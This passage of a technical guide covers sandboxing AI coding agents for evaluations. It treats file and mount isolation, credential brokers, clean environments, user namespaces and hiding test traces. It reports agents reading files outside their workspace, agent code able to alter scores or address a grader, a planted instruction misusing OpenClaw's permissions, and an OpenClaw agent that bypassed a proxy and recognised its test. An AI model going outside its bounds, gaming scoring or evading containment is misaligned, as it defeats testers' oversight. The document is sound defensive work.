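By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, but it can read almost the entire computer. For example, `touch ~/test` fails, while `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` prints the key. Anthropic warns that the readable files include credentials and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block.

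Zed's default is similar, and NVIDIA lists blocking writes outside the workspace as mandatory but blocking reads only as recommended. Allowing reads more widely than writes makes some sense on a developer's machine, where compilers and package managers read files in many places. In a test, the tester knows which programs the task needs and can leave out the rest.

Claude Code users can block reads of the home directory with `denyRead` and allow the project again with `allowRead`. If the project's path is written as `.`, these rules belong in the project's settings, because `.` in the user's personal settings means `~/.claude`. `denyRead` doesn't stop Claude Code's own Read tool, which runs outside the sandbox. For a test, it is safer to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine that has none of the tester's files.

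Agents often look outside their workspace even when nobody has planted instructions. *AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 80 tasks from students' academic work, each in a Docker container. A rule-based program checked the tool calls and recorded 217 serious boundary violations for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 146 for Qwen3.5-397B, mostly access to files outside the workspace. On a 100-point scale for staying within bounds, these models scored 31.6 and 34.4, while the two Claude models scored about 84.

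Lu and colleagues suggest that repeated failures may lead an agent to search more widely. An agent that can't find a data file might search the home directory for it and print the tester's keys without intending any harm.

### Mounts that undo the jail

The most dangerous mount is the container engine's control socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`, because it exposes the whole host to the command. Testers sometimes mount it so that a task can build images. Podman and containerd have similar sockets. Mounting the socket for D-Bus, the desktop message service, is also risky. Bubblewrap's maintainers warn that a command can use it to start programs through systemd, outside the sandbox.

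An easier mistake is mounting a directory one level too high. A task package in AcademiClaw, for example, has the agent's instructions in `workspace/` and the scoring program in `eval/rubric.py`. Lu and colleagues withhold the scoring program from the agent. If a tester mounted the whole package, the agent could read how to get full marks, and with write access it could change the scoring. Directories that hold the Compose file, the harness's settings or results from other runs should stay outside the jail too.

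The workspace can contain answers. If it is a Git repository, its history may include the later commit that fixed the bug, so the tester should remove later history before the run. The workspace should also be an independent copy rather than a linked Git worktree, which shares the main repository's `.git` directory. Claude Code lets commands in a linked worktree write to that shared directory, except to its hooks and configuration.

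Symbolic links are a problem when programs outside the jail follow them. In the jail, a link to `/home/tester/.ssh` leads nowhere because that directory doesn't exist there. If the harness opens the same link on the host, it reaches the real keys. An agent could also replace a directory with a link to something else before the harness mounts that path for the next run. Zed guards against this by opening the approved path and keeping the file descriptor, which still refers to the same object if the path changes. A simpler defense is for the harness to create a new directory for each run, under a parent that no jail can write to.

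If several jails can write to the same package cache, such as `pip`'s, one agent can leave a modified package or a solution there, and a later run may use it. Each run should have its own copy of the cache or read-only access to a shared one.

### What Inspect checks before it allows a mount

Inspect blocks mounts that give a Docker jail write access to host files or directories. UK AISI explains that write access to even one directory can let an agent affect later tests. The agent might rewrite `compose.yml` to give future runs more privileges, or use a symbolic link to make a later mount expose other host files.

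A tester can share a directory read-only by adding `:ro` to the mount. Inspect then requires Docker Engine 25, Compose 2.24 and Linux 5.12 or later. It also checks that the container runtime can keep any mounts inside the shared directory read-only, because an external disk attached below that directory could otherwise still be writable. Inspect rejects the mount if the container's privileges or mount options could make it writable again.

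These checks cover only mounts. A privileged container, a host device or a Docker socket can still give the agent access to the host.

The setting `unsafe_allow_writable_host_mounts: true` permits writable mounts for every service in the Compose file and skips the compatibility checks for read-only mounts. A tester who turns it on for one results directory therefore loses protection elsewhere in the file. UK AISI recommends copying files in or using a Docker-managed volume.

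### Moving data in and out

Copying works with every type of jail. Inspect's `read_file()` looks up the path inside the container, so a symbolic link can't reach the host. But if the harness reads as root, a link can lead to a file in the container that the agent isn't allowed to read. UK AISI advises passing the name of the agent's user to `read_file()`, which then applies that user's permissions.

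A Docker-managed volume is better for large amounts of data or for several containers that need the same files. The harness should create a new volume for each run and delete it afterwards.

An overlay combines an unchanged original with a separate directory for changes. In bubblewrap, these options can replace the `--bind` line for the workspace:

```
--overlay-src /srv/tasks/17/project
--overlay /srv/runs/0417/changes /srv/runs/0417/work /workspace
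```

The command sees the complete project in `/workspace`, but the kernel stores the command's writes in `changes`. The kernel also needs an empty `work` directory for its own use, on the same file system as `changes`. If nobody needs the changes, `--tmp-overlay` keeps them in memory until the jail ends.

Lu and colleagues get a similar record by taking a snapshot of the files before and after each run. They score only the files that the agent created or changed.

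| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Works with any jail and leaves the original untouched | Slow for large data |
| Docker-managed volume | Handles large data and several containers | Usually has no size limit, and the harness must delete it |
| Overlay | Starts quickly and records changes separately | Needs kernel support, and deletions appear as special marker files |

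### Why the results can still run code

After the run, the workspace may contain files that make programs on the host run the agent's code. A repository's hooks and configuration can do this as soon as the tester uses Git. Git's documentation warns against running Git commands in a repository whose `.git` directory comes from an untrusted source. Some shell prompts run Git each time they appear, so changing into the directory could run the agent's code. According to CVE (2026), a manipulated agent in the code editor Cursor could write hooks and Git settings that later ran outside the sandbox. Version 2.5 fixed this.

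By default, Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user. This check doesn't protect a tester who starts a bubblewrap jail under their own login, because files written in the jail belong to the tester on the host.

Cloning is generally safer because a clone doesn't copy the hooks or configuration. The Git developer Jeff King advised running `git clone --no-local` on an untrusted repository and looking only at the clone, though he added that nobody does this. For a test, it is easier to leave out every `.git` directory and compare the remaining files with the original using `diff -ruN --no-dereference`.

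Other tools carry similar risks. According to Zed's documentation, an editor's Rust support can run code from the project. `make` and `pytest` can do the same if the tester runs them on the host. A file in Python's pickle format, which programs use to save objects and sometimes machine learning models, can call functions when a program loads it, so the harness should accept JSON or plain text instead.

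Archives can place files outside the directory where the harness unpacks them. Python's *Implement PEP 706* recommends inspecting untrusted archives first and setting `filter='data'` when unpacking them with `tarfile`. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF-2025-6* (2025) describes a flaw that allowed links to point outside the destination despite this filter, so Python also needs to be up to date.

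Coding assistants that work in a developer's real project need to protect configuration files during the run. Claude Code blocks writes to its own settings, shell start-up files, editor settings, and Git hooks and configuration, and it doesn't let users exempt individual paths. NVIDIA also recommends that user approval not override such protection. In a test, the agent may have a good reason to edit some of these files, and it can be allowed to do so in a disposable workspace, provided that nobody opens the workspace with ordinary tools afterwards.

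### Collecting and scoring the results

For a coding task, the harness can proceed as follows:

1. It stops every process in the jail so that no file changes during collection. Inspect's `read_file()` needs a running container, so there the harness stops only the agent's remaining processes.
2. It reads the files on a list that the tester wrote in advance, each with a size limit. If the names aren't known beforehand, the tester can permit certain directories and file types.
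3. It saves the contents as new files without permission to execute them.
4. It starts a fresh jail with a clean copy of the project, adds the collected files, and then adds the tester's own tests and test configuration.
5. It runs the tests there without a network connection, reads the result as plain data and calculates the score outside.
6. It deletes both workspaces once the tester no longer needs them.

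With bubblewrap, the collected files are on the host, so the second step needs protection against links. This function opens each part of the path separately and refuses symbolic links:

```python
import os
import stat

def collect(workspace, path, limit):
    *folders, name = path.split("/")
    if ".." in folders or name in ("", ".."):
        raise ValueError("This path is not allowed.")
    here = os.open(workspace, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY)
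    try:
        for folder in folders:
            below = os.open(folder, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY
                            | os.O_NOFOLLOW, dir_fd=here)
            os.close(here)
            here = below
        fd = os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW
                     | os.O_NONBLOCK, dir_fd=here)
    finally:
        os.close(here)
    try:
        if not stat.S_ISREG(os.fstat(fd).st_mode):
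            raise ValueError("This is not a regular file.")
        with open(fd, "rb", closefd=False) as file:
            data = file.read(limit + 1)
    finally:
        os.close(fd)
    if len(data) > limit:
        raise ValueError("This file is too large.")
    return data
```

`O_NOFOLLOW` makes the kernel refuse to open a symbolic link. `O_NONBLOCK` keeps the harness from waiting forever if the agent has created a named pipe, which looks like a file but delivers data only when another program writes to it. The function reads at most one byte more than the limit, so a huge file can't fill the harness's memory.

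A fresh jail protects the host during scoring but doesn't prevent cheating. When `pytest` imports the agent's code, that code runs in the same process as the tests and can change their results. It can also read any expected answers in the scoring jail. If the task allows it, the harness should run the agent's program as a separate process, send it inputs and compare the outputs with answers kept outside the jail. If another language model grades the work, the tester should also check high-scoring submissions for text addressed to the grader.

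## Giving the command a clean environment and no credentials

Even a jail with a well-chosen file tree can contain the tester's API keys, because a process inherits environment variables from its parent. The harness should build a short list of variables from scratch instead of passing on its own environment. If a task needs a real key, the key should stay outside the jail wherever possible.

### How a key gets from the terminal to the command

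A program that starts a new process can choose which environment variables to give it, but most library functions for starting programs pass on the caller's whole environment by default.

Suppose a developer's `~/.zshrc` exports `OPENAI_API_KEY`. Every program the developer starts from the terminal inherits the key, including the harness, which needs it to call the model. But if the harness calls Python's `subprocess.run(["bwrap", ...])` without an `env` argument, bubblewrap inherits the key too and passes it to the agent's command. The agent can then print the key by running `env`.

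Bubblewrap keeps all inherited environment variables unless the caller tells it otherwise. In Ubuntu's manual page for version 0.11.0, `--setenv` sets a variable and `--unsetenv` removes one. `--clearenv` removes everything except `PWD` (the current directory) and any variables that later `--setenv` options add, so it should come before those options. An older manual page from Debian doesn't list `--clearenv`. BuildStream, a build tool, gets the same result by adding an `--unsetenv` option for every host variable that isn't on its own list.

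It is safer to start `bwrap` with a clean environment than to rely on `--clearenv`, which takes effect only after `bwrap` has started. The `bwrap` process may still hold the original keys in memory, where a jailed command might be able to read them. The harness also shouldn't pass secrets with `--setenv`, because other users on the host can normally see a program's arguments.

A Docker container doesn't inherit the terminal's environment variables. It gets the ones defined in the image, on the command line or in the Compose file, plus a few that Docker sets, such as `HOSTNAME`. *SeClaw* (2026), which tests agent security, takes each container's variables from the task's configuration and starts a fresh container for every run.

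Keys can still enter a container through a careless setting. The option `-e GITHUB_TOKEN`, with no value, copies the variable from the terminal, and a Compose entry without a value does the same. An `env_file` line can load a whole `.env` file. Docker can also add the proxy settings in `~/.docker/config.json` to every new container, and a company proxy's address sometimes includes a password. Docker's secrets feature moves a key from a variable to a file under `/run/secrets`, but a command that can read the file can still get the key.

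### Variables that change what a program runs

Some variables contain no secret but change which code a program loads or which files it uses.

| Variable | Effect |
|---|---|
| `LD_PRELOAD` | Makes most programs load a chosen library before their own |
| `BASH_ENV` | Makes Bash run a chosen file before a script or a `bash -c` command |
| `PYTHONPATH` | Adds directories that Python searches before its standard library |
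| `NODE_OPTIONS` | Adds options to every Node.js program, including one that loads a file first |
| `PYTEST_ADDOPTS` | Adds options to every `pytest` run |
| `GIT_DIR`, `GIT_WORK_TREE` | Tell Git which repository and files to use |
| `GIT_SSH_COMMAND`, `GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF` | Name a program for Git to run |

An agent with a free shell gains little by setting these variables for its own commands, since it can already run any code in the jail. More commonly, an inherited value changes the test by accident. If the tester's `PYTHONPATH` contains a directory that doesn't exist in the jail, a program may work on the host and fail in the test. Git sets `GIT_DIR` when it runs a hook, so a harness started from a hook can pass on a value that makes Git commands in the jail fail or use the wrong repository.

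The security problem arises if the agent can set environment variables for a process that has more access than the jail. Some harnesses let the model supply variables along with a command. If the harness adds them to the environment of `bwrap` or `docker` on the host, a variable such as `LD_PRELOAD` can make the host program load the agent's code. The harness should therefore set the model's variables only for the final command inside the jail.

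Scoring needs a fresh environment for the same reason. If the harness keeps one shell open for the whole run and then starts the scoring program in it, a `PYTHONPATH` that the agent set earlier still applies. The tester may not notice this from the result. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents where untrusted code could run and concludes that an agent's final answer and workspace can't reliably show whether the code ran. The study checked the environment separately to find out.

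### Building the list from nothing

A harness that copies the tester's environment and removes secrets by variable name would have to anticipate every name that a tool or a colleague might choose later. For example, a filter that removes every variable whose name contains `KEY`, `TOKEN` or `SECRET` would miss `MYSQL_PWD` and `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. It would also miss `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, which holds the path of a socket through which programs can log in with the tester's SSH keys. Yet it would remove the `GPG_KEY` variable in the official Python 3.12 image, which only identifies a public key.

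As with the file tree, it is safer to start with an empty environment and add whatever the first trial run shows to be missing. Pirch and colleagues recommend the same for credentials, which a component should receive only if somebody explicitly grants them.

This list suits the Python jail from the previous section:

```python
import subprocess

CLEAN_ENV = {
    "PATH": "/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin",
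    "HOME": "/home/agent",
    "USER": "agent",
    "TMPDIR": "/tmp",
    "LANG": "C.UTF-8",
    "TZ": "UTC",
    "TERM": "dumb",
    "COLUMNS": "80",
    "PYTHONHASHSEED": "0",
}

subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/bwrap", *options, "--", *command],
               env=CLEAN_ENV)
```

Here `options` stands for bubblewrap's arguments and `command` for the agent's command. `PATH` lists only directories that the agent can't change, and `HOME` and `TMPDIR` point to the jail's temporary directories. `TERM=dumb` marks the terminal as unable to show colours or move the cursor, so programs should leave the control characters for these out of their output.

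Setting `LANG`, `TZ`, `COLUMNS` and `PYTHONHASHSEED` makes runs easier to repeat. These variables fix the language and character encoding, the time zone, the line width, and the seed that affects the order in which Python iterates over a set of strings. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports fixing all four, along with the order of tool outputs and where they were cut. When the experimenters replayed 100 actions, the output was byte-for-byte identical every time. A fixed seed can hide bugs that depend on set order, so a tester who wants to catch them should score the work with several seeds.

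With Docker, the same values go under `environment` in the Compose file, but the image's own variables remain. If the command must receive only the listed variables, the harness can start it through `/usr/bin/env -i`, followed by the variables and the command. In either type of jail, running `env` shows which variables are set. Bubblewrap adds `PWD`, and Bash adds a few others.

### Start-up files can bring the variables back

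A login shell, started with `bash --login`, reads `/etc/profile` and then a personal file such as `~/.bash_profile` or `~/.profile`. These files can replace `PATH` and export other variables. A plain `bash -c` command doesn't read them. The harness author should use plain `bash -c` and check how an existing harness starts its shell.

This matters most when the jail lets the agent read the real home directory. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in `.bashrc` exports, world-readable configuration files, and workspace `.env` files. A login shell could load exported keys like these into an environment that the harness had just cleaned. An empty home directory has no such keys to load, but the agent can write its own `.profile` there, which would affect later login shells. OpenAI lists `allow_login_shell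 = false` as optional hardening for Codex.

### The settings in Codex and Claude Code

Codex can build a command's environment from nothing. Its `shell_environment_policy` configuration table accepts `inherit = "none"`, which drops the user's variables, and `set`, which adds chosen ones. With `inherit = "all"`, Codex keeps the user's variables and can remove those whose names match a pattern, but this has the weaknesses of any filter. Setting the policy explicitly is better than relying on the default.

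Codex cloud makes secrets available during the setup phase and removes them before the agent starts. This doesn't remove any copies that a setup script has made. If the script wrote a package server's token to `.npmrc`, for example, the agent can still read it there, so the script should delete the file before it exits.

In Claude Code, each `deny` entry in the `sandbox.credentials` setting either unsets one environment variable before every sandboxed command or blocks reads of one file or directory. Any settings file can add an entry, and no other settings file can cancel it. Anthropic supplies no built-in list, so a key that the user forgets to name stays readable.

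The `deny` entries cover only sandboxed shell commands. Hooks and other programs that Claude Code starts still get the variables, unless the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, which strips credentials from all of them. If the user turns off file isolation, the entries for files stop working, but those for variables still work. The tester can start Claude Code with a clean environment plus the one model key it needs, and deny that key to commands.

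Putting the whole coding agent in a container doesn't remove this last key. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal Codex's own credentials from a development container if the user has turned off the inner sandbox.

### How much access to give

Most coding tasks need no credential. For the others, the tester should choose the weakest form of access that lets the task work. In the table, the command is assumed to be hostile.

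| What the jail contains | What the command can gain |
|---|---|
| No credential | Nothing |
| A dummy key | Nothing, though it may recognise the test |
| A short-lived token limited to the test | Everything the token permits, possibly from another machine, until it expires |
| Access to a credential broker | The requests that the broker allows, for as long as it accepts them |
| The tester's normal key | Everything the tester can do with that key, until somebody revokes it |

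A *dummy key* is a made-up value for programs that won't start without a key. If the program also needs replies from the service, the tester can run an imitation of the service inside the jail and set it to accept the dummy key. This works well for testing a payment system, for example, where the agent has to call the service correctly but no money should move.

If the task needs a real service, the tester can use a *short-lived token*. The tester should create it for one run, in an account that contains nothing else, and give it only the rights the task requires. A token that can read one test repository for an hour is much less dangerous than a personal token for the tester's whole GitHub account. The harness should also revoke the short-lived token when the run ends, because an expiry time that allows for the longest possible run leaves the token valid too long after a short one.

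Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls ordinary API tokens in variables or files the simplest but least secure method. A job can instead exchange a workload identity token, which proves which job is running, for a very short-lived access token. The operator can cancel the identity when the job ends. Many services don't accept such identities directly, so the operator may have to build the exchange service. A proxy offers the most control, but somebody has to intercept the traffic and write the rules. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this comparison because it offers sandboxes with its own credential proxy.

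A *credential broker* is a service outside the jail that adds a secret to approved requests, so the command never has the secret. *Caging the Agents* describes a broker for the model key of an agent that runs inside its container. The agent sends its request to a local port, where a second container adds the key and forwards the request to Anthropic's service. The broker also limits the destinations, the number of requests and their size. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker but can't copy the key.

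Some credential may have to remain in the jail even with a broker. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes an agent environment that holds a key that can only connect that environment to OpenAI's service. Agent-written code can read this key, so the application's more powerful key has to stay outside. OpenAI also points out that a secrets manager doesn't protect a secret once it is in the environment.

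### Claude Code's placeholders

Many programs expect to find a token in a variable and add it to their requests themselves. Claude Code can support them with a broker that leaves a placeholder in the variable, a method called masking. Suppose a user masks `GH_TOKEN` and names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive the real value. A request then works as follows:

1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and puts it in `GH_TOKEN` for sandboxed commands.
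2. The command reads the variable and writes the placeholder into its request, as it would a real token.
3. The request goes to Claude Code's proxy on the host, which checks the destination against the domain allowlist.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, because it would otherwise be unable to find the placeholder.
5. If the destination is `api.github.com`, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection.

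If the command prints `GH_TOKEN`, only the placeholder appears in the log. Sending it to any other host doesn't reveal the token either.

For the proxy to replace the placeholder with the real token, the user has to turn on `network.tlsTerminate`, the experimental option for decrypting traffic. Without it, the service receives the placeholder and rejects the login, without exposing the real token. The destination must also be in both the domain allowlist and the entry's own list, `injectHosts`. The user should always set `injectHosts`, because without it the proxy inserts the real token for every allowed domain, and a token meant for one service could reach all the others.

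Claude Code accepts masking rules only from the user's own settings, an administrator or the command line. It ignores them in a repository's settings files because a malicious repository could otherwise use them to send the token to an attacker's host. If another setting denies the same variable, the denial takes precedence and the command gets no placeholder.

Masking can also cover a file, but a mistake is most likely to expose the secret here. The user can supply a pattern that marks the secret part of the file. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default gives a warning and skips the entry, so on Linux the command can read the real file. Denying the file is safer if the pattern might not always match. Claude Code automatically blocks access if the entry names a directory, a file larger than 8 MiB or one that isn't UTF-8 text. On macOS, it normally blocks all masked files.

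Programs use a secret key to sign requests to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, so replacing the key afterwards would make the signature wrong. Claude Code's proxy therefore calculates a new signature, but it can do so only if the user has masked both the access key and the secret key. It can't re-sign streaming uploads or links that a program has signed in advance, so those requests fail.

A similar broker could also leak secrets through replies. If an approved service repeats the request's headers in its answer, as some debugging services do, the command could read the real token there. The broker should insert secrets only for services that don't do this, or remove the secrets from replies.

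### What a broker cannot prevent

A broker hides the token from the command, but the command can still misuse the access it grants. If the token allows deleting a repository, the command can send a request through the broker to delete one. It can also run up costs on a paid service or copy the workspace into a public comment.

Red Hat (2026) offers OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on its developer platform. The agent has permission to edit the user's area of a shared cluster, which it needs to deploy an application for the user. A planted instruction could make it use the same permission to change or remove an existing application, and hiding the login details wouldn't prevent that.

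The token's permissions should therefore be as narrow as they would be if the token were inside the jail. The broker can add rules that the service doesn't offer. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a few lines of code refuse every request that doesn't use GET, the method for fetching data. For a test, the broker can also permit only the required paths, limit the number of requests and spending per run, and log each request. A service account that holds only test data limits the damage if one of these rules contains a mistake.

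### What OpenClaw learned inside a sandbox

A jail with no real credentials can still reveal who runs it. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which the institute put OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed. At first, the sandbox blocked all outside network access except to internal proxies for language models.

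The agent named the institute and worked out the full name of an employee. It also identified the cloud provider and parts of the internal network, and recognised that it was in a test environment. The information came from ordinary technical details:

| What the agent inferred | Where it found the information |
|---|---|
| The organisation | Domain names in the network configuration and in TLS certificates, which identify servers on encrypted connections |
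| The employee's full name | A username in the container's DNS settings |
| The cloud provider and hardware | Hardware identifiers and system version strings |
| How model requests travel and log in | The agent's own configuration files |
| The institute's research history | More than a thousand names of specially trained models, returned by a single request |

The staff tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept recovering the same information in other ways. They added a proxy that hid the institute's internal addresses and gave the agent only dummy keys and substitute addresses for the models. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to external services and found the institute's domain name in their certificates. Dummy keys can keep real ones out of the jail, but they don't hide names that appear elsewhere.

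The experiment shows how much a capable agent can infer when it tries, but not how often agents would try on their own, because the staff had told this one to investigate. UK AISI is concerned that an agent could use such details to find weaknesses, or pass them to outside services because of planted instructions or its own reasoning.

The strict jail in this report removes most of these sources. The agent's configuration files and model connection stay with the harness, and without a network the command can't read certificates or request a list of models. If a test needs a model service, the broker should permit only requests to generate text, since an agent rarely needs to list every model on the account.

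Some traces require separate attention:

- **DNS settings.** Docker may copy search domains from the host into `/etc/resolv.conf`. The tester can supply a neutral file.
- **Host paths.** The list of mounts that a process can read in `/proc/self/mountinfo` often includes the original path of a bind mount. A workspace in `/home/alice/agent-safety-tests` gives away both the tester's name and the purpose. Paths such as `/srv/runs/0417` reveal less.
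- **Names in the workspace.** Git history, package metadata and comments can contain the names of employees or of the test.
- **Hardware and kernel details.** These are difficult to hide completely. gVisor and microVMs conceal some of them but have recognisable details of their own.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes similar precautions for Codex agents that interact with test environments over a network. Before each independent run, the researchers clear the agent's saved state except for its login and a few settings, and they give parallel runs separate directories. They also replace each task's private name with a random one. In earlier versions of their setup, agents could see public game identifiers. The researchers say these measures offer no formal guarantee, and that a capable agent may still recognise a public task from what it observes.

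### When an empty environment reveals the test

UK AISI points out that removing every trace can itself reveal a test. A developer's machine normally has a network connection, a shell history and half-finished projects. An agent that finds an empty home directory, nine environment variables and no network may conclude that somebody is testing it. It might then behave more carefully than usual, or perform badly to appear less capable.

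Each trial in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* ran in a virtual machine with a minimal Python installation and no network adapter. The paper mentions as a limitation that the agents may have recognised the evaluation and changed their behaviour.

Recognising the test usually makes little difference when the test measures whether a model can fix a bug, unless the model has a reason to hide its ability. But the result may be misleading if the test checks whether the model reads private files when nobody seems to be watching.

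The tester can add invented files to the jail, such as a Git configuration for a fictional developer, a few old projects and a believable shell history. The details should agree with one another, and none should come from a real person's machine. The tester can also run the same task in a jail without these files. If the agent behaves differently, the files probably affect the result, but similar behaviour doesn't prove that the agent failed to recognise the test. Neither jail should contain real credentials, since a made-up token looks just as convincing until the agent tries to use it.

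## Running as a non-root user and hiding other processes

A clean environment keeps the harness's keys out of the command's own variables. But on Linux, a process can often read the variables of other processes run by the same user. The builder therefore also has to choose the command's user ID and privileges and limit which processes the command can see.

### Root with and without a user namespace

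Docker doesn't create a user namespace by default. A process with user ID 0 in the container therefore also has user ID 0 on the host, and only the container's smaller file tree, reduced capabilities and filters restrict it. Docker's default capabilities still let root ignore file permissions. If the tester mounts a home directory by mistake, root in the container can read everything there, including private keys that only their owner may read.

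In a user namespace, the kernel translates IDs between the inside and the outside. Each process has a file named `uid_map` under `/proc` that contains the translation. For a container with its own range of IDs, it might contain this line:

```
0 100000 65536
```

The first number is the lowest ID inside, the second is the matching ID outside, and the third is how many IDs the line covers. Root inside is user 100000 on the host, user 1000 inside is 101000, and the last ID, 65535, is 165535. The administrator should reserve this range so that no real account uses it.

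Suppose root in this container creates a file in a shared directory. `ls -ln` shows the owner as 0 inside the container and 100000 on the host. If the tester has also mounted a private key that belongs to host user 1000, the container shows its owner as 65534, Linux's usual stand-in for IDs that have no mapping. The kernel compares the host IDs, 100000 and 1000, and refuses access. Root in the container can't override this because, according to Linux man-pages, root's power to ignore permissions works on a file only if the file's user and group both have a mapping in the namespace. Root could still read a file that everyone is allowed to read.

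Bubblewrap gives less protection here, because an ordinary user may map only their own ID. If user 1000 starts `bwrap` with `--uid 0`, the user ID map is `0 1000 1`. Root in the jail then has the tester's user ID on the host and can read the mounted key, so the builder has to get the mounts right.

Mapping a whole range of user IDs takes privileges that a root-owned service or the helper program `newuidmap` can supply. The helper looks up each user's permitted range in `/etc/subuid`. Wang and Zheng list that file as a requirement of rootless Docker, whose daemon runs as an ordinary user. With the standard daemon, the administrator can turn on mapping for containers with the `userns-remap` setting. In every case, the kernel accepts only one write to the map, so a command can't extend it later.

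### Starting without privileges

A command should run as a non-root user even if a user namespace makes root harmless on the host. The Docker image that Inspect uses by default starts commands as root. This Compose file changes that and removes the other usual sources of privilege:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: agent-image:1.0.0
    init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    network_mode: none
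    user: "1000:1000"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
```

The workspace has to belong to user 1000, or the agent can't edit it. Inspect's `exec()` method also accepts a `user` for each command. If a tool omits it, the command runs as the container's default user, so setting that default to 1000 covers this case. `exec_remote()` can switch to another user only if Inspect's helper server runs as root in the container, so with the settings above, the tester should leave out its `user` option.

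With bubblewrap, the corresponding options are these:

```
--unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc
--uid 1000 --gid 1000
--disable-userns
--cap-drop ALL
```

Bubblewrap sets `no_new_privs` automatically. `--cap-drop ALL` matters if someone runs the harness as root, because `bwrap` then lets the command keep its capabilities by default. `--unshare-ipc` isolates shared memory and message queues, which programs run by the same user could otherwise use to communicate.

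The builder should also remove setuid programs from the image. Debian-based images usually contain several, such as `su`, `mount` and `passwd`, and a coding task needs none of them. A line in the Dockerfile can clear the setuid and setgid markings:

```
RUN find / -xdev -type f -perm /6000 -exec chmod a-s {} +
```

These measures overlap, so a mistake in one usually leaves another in place:

| Mistake | What still limits the command |
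|---|---|
| The command runs as root | Without capabilities, it can't mount file systems or ignore permissions, but it can change files that belong to root |
| Docker keeps its standard capabilities | A non-root command starts with none of them active, and no_new_privs stops it from gaining them by starting another program |
| A setuid program remains in the image | no_new_privs makes the kernel ignore the marking |
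| The no_new_privs flag is missing | An image without setuid programs gives the command nothing to exploit; if one remains, dropping all capabilities leaves it with a weak root |

A user namespace adds another safeguard. If a setuid program's owner or group has no mapping in the namespace, the kernel runs the program without changing the caller's ID.

Podala Narasimha uses the same combination in a Kubernetes example, which sets `runAsNonRoot`, drops all capabilities, makes the root file system read-only and sets `allowPrivilegeEscalation` to `false`, which turns on no_new_privs. `runAsNonRoot` makes Kubernetes refuse to start a container that would run as root, but it doesn't choose a user. Forgetting to set a non-root user therefore causes an error instead of a weaker jail. The example also runs the container under gVisor to protect the host's kernel.

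### What a non-root user is good for

UK AISI warns Inspect users not to rely on a non-root user to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may get root in its container.

This warning is a safer basis for a design than NVIDIA's description of OpenShell, which says an agent has no mechanism for gaining privileges, since the sandbox has no `sudo` and no setuid programs. Removing those programs closes the ordinary routes to root, but an agent could still exploit a flaw in the kernel or in a service that runs as root in the same container, and a tester can't rule out unpublished flaws.

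Running the agent as a non-root user is still worth the small effort. It prevents accidents, such as a command deleting the container's system programs. It also keeps the agent from reaching much of the kernel's code for mounting and configuring devices, because the kernel checks for a capability before running that code. To get root, the agent would have to do something unusual, which may show up in the log.

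Running the agent as a non-root user is a poor way to keep secrets inside the jail. A tester might put the expected answers in a directory that only root can read and run the agent as user 1000, but an agent that gets root can read them. Root in the container would not expose answers kept on the host. The tester can check a design by assuming that the agent is already root in the container. If that would expose anything more valuable than the container's own contents, the tester needs to move it or choose stronger isolation.

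### The trade-off in unprivileged user namespaces

User namespaces let bubblewrap run without root, so a mistake in bubblewrap exposes only the tester's own account. According to the Linux man-pages, developers had reserved many kernel features for root because they could confuse setuid programs. The kernel can generally offer these features safely inside a user namespace because nobody there can gain more privilege than that namespace's root has.

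That reasoning depends on the kernel code being correct, and user namespaces let ordinary users reach more of that code. An ordinary user inside one can mount `/proc`, in-memory file systems and, since Linux 5.11, overlays, and can configure a private network. Without user namespaces, an attacker would usually need to be root to exploit a flaw in this code.

Two old permission bugs arose because user namespaces changed who could use certain features. The first affected files that deny access to one group but grant it to everyone else. This worked when only a privileged process could leave a group, but user namespaces let ordinary users drop the group and open the file until Linux 3.19 restricted this. The second bug let a root process without the privilege to attach capabilities to program files attach them anyway through a new namespace. Linux 5.12 fixed it.

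A jail's builder can get most of the benefit without exposing this code to the agent. Bubblewrap needs to create namespaces only at the start, and a coding task rarely needs to create any. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option stops the command it runs from creating more user namespaces. Docker's standard seccomp filter also blocks this for containers without the relevant capability. The remaining exposure comes from other accounts and programs on the host, which matters little on a dedicated test machine but more on a server with many users. Sandlock, which doesn't use namespaces, is an alternative for such servers.

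### Ubuntu's restriction and the exception for bwrap

Ubuntu enforces its restriction on user namespaces through AppArmor, a kernel feature that applies rules to individual programs. This command shows whether the restriction is active:

```
sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns
```

If it prints 0, or an error that the setting doesn't exist, the builder doesn't need to do anything. If it prints 1, `bwrap` needs an AppArmor profile (a small file of rules) that lets it create user namespaces. Anthropic provides one for Claude Code and notes that the profile applies only to `bwrap`, not to the commands that run inside the sandbox.

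The profile is narrower than lifting the restriction for every program, but any user can still start `bwrap`. Whichever fix the builder chooses, the harness should stop with an error when `bwrap` fails and never retry the command without it.

### What the process table shows

Linux lists processes in `/proc`, a directory whose contents the kernel generates when a program reads them. Each process has a subdirectory named after its process ID. Tools such as `ps` get their information from `/proc`.

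| Entry for each process | What it contains | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| `cmdline` | The program's name and all its arguments | Every user |
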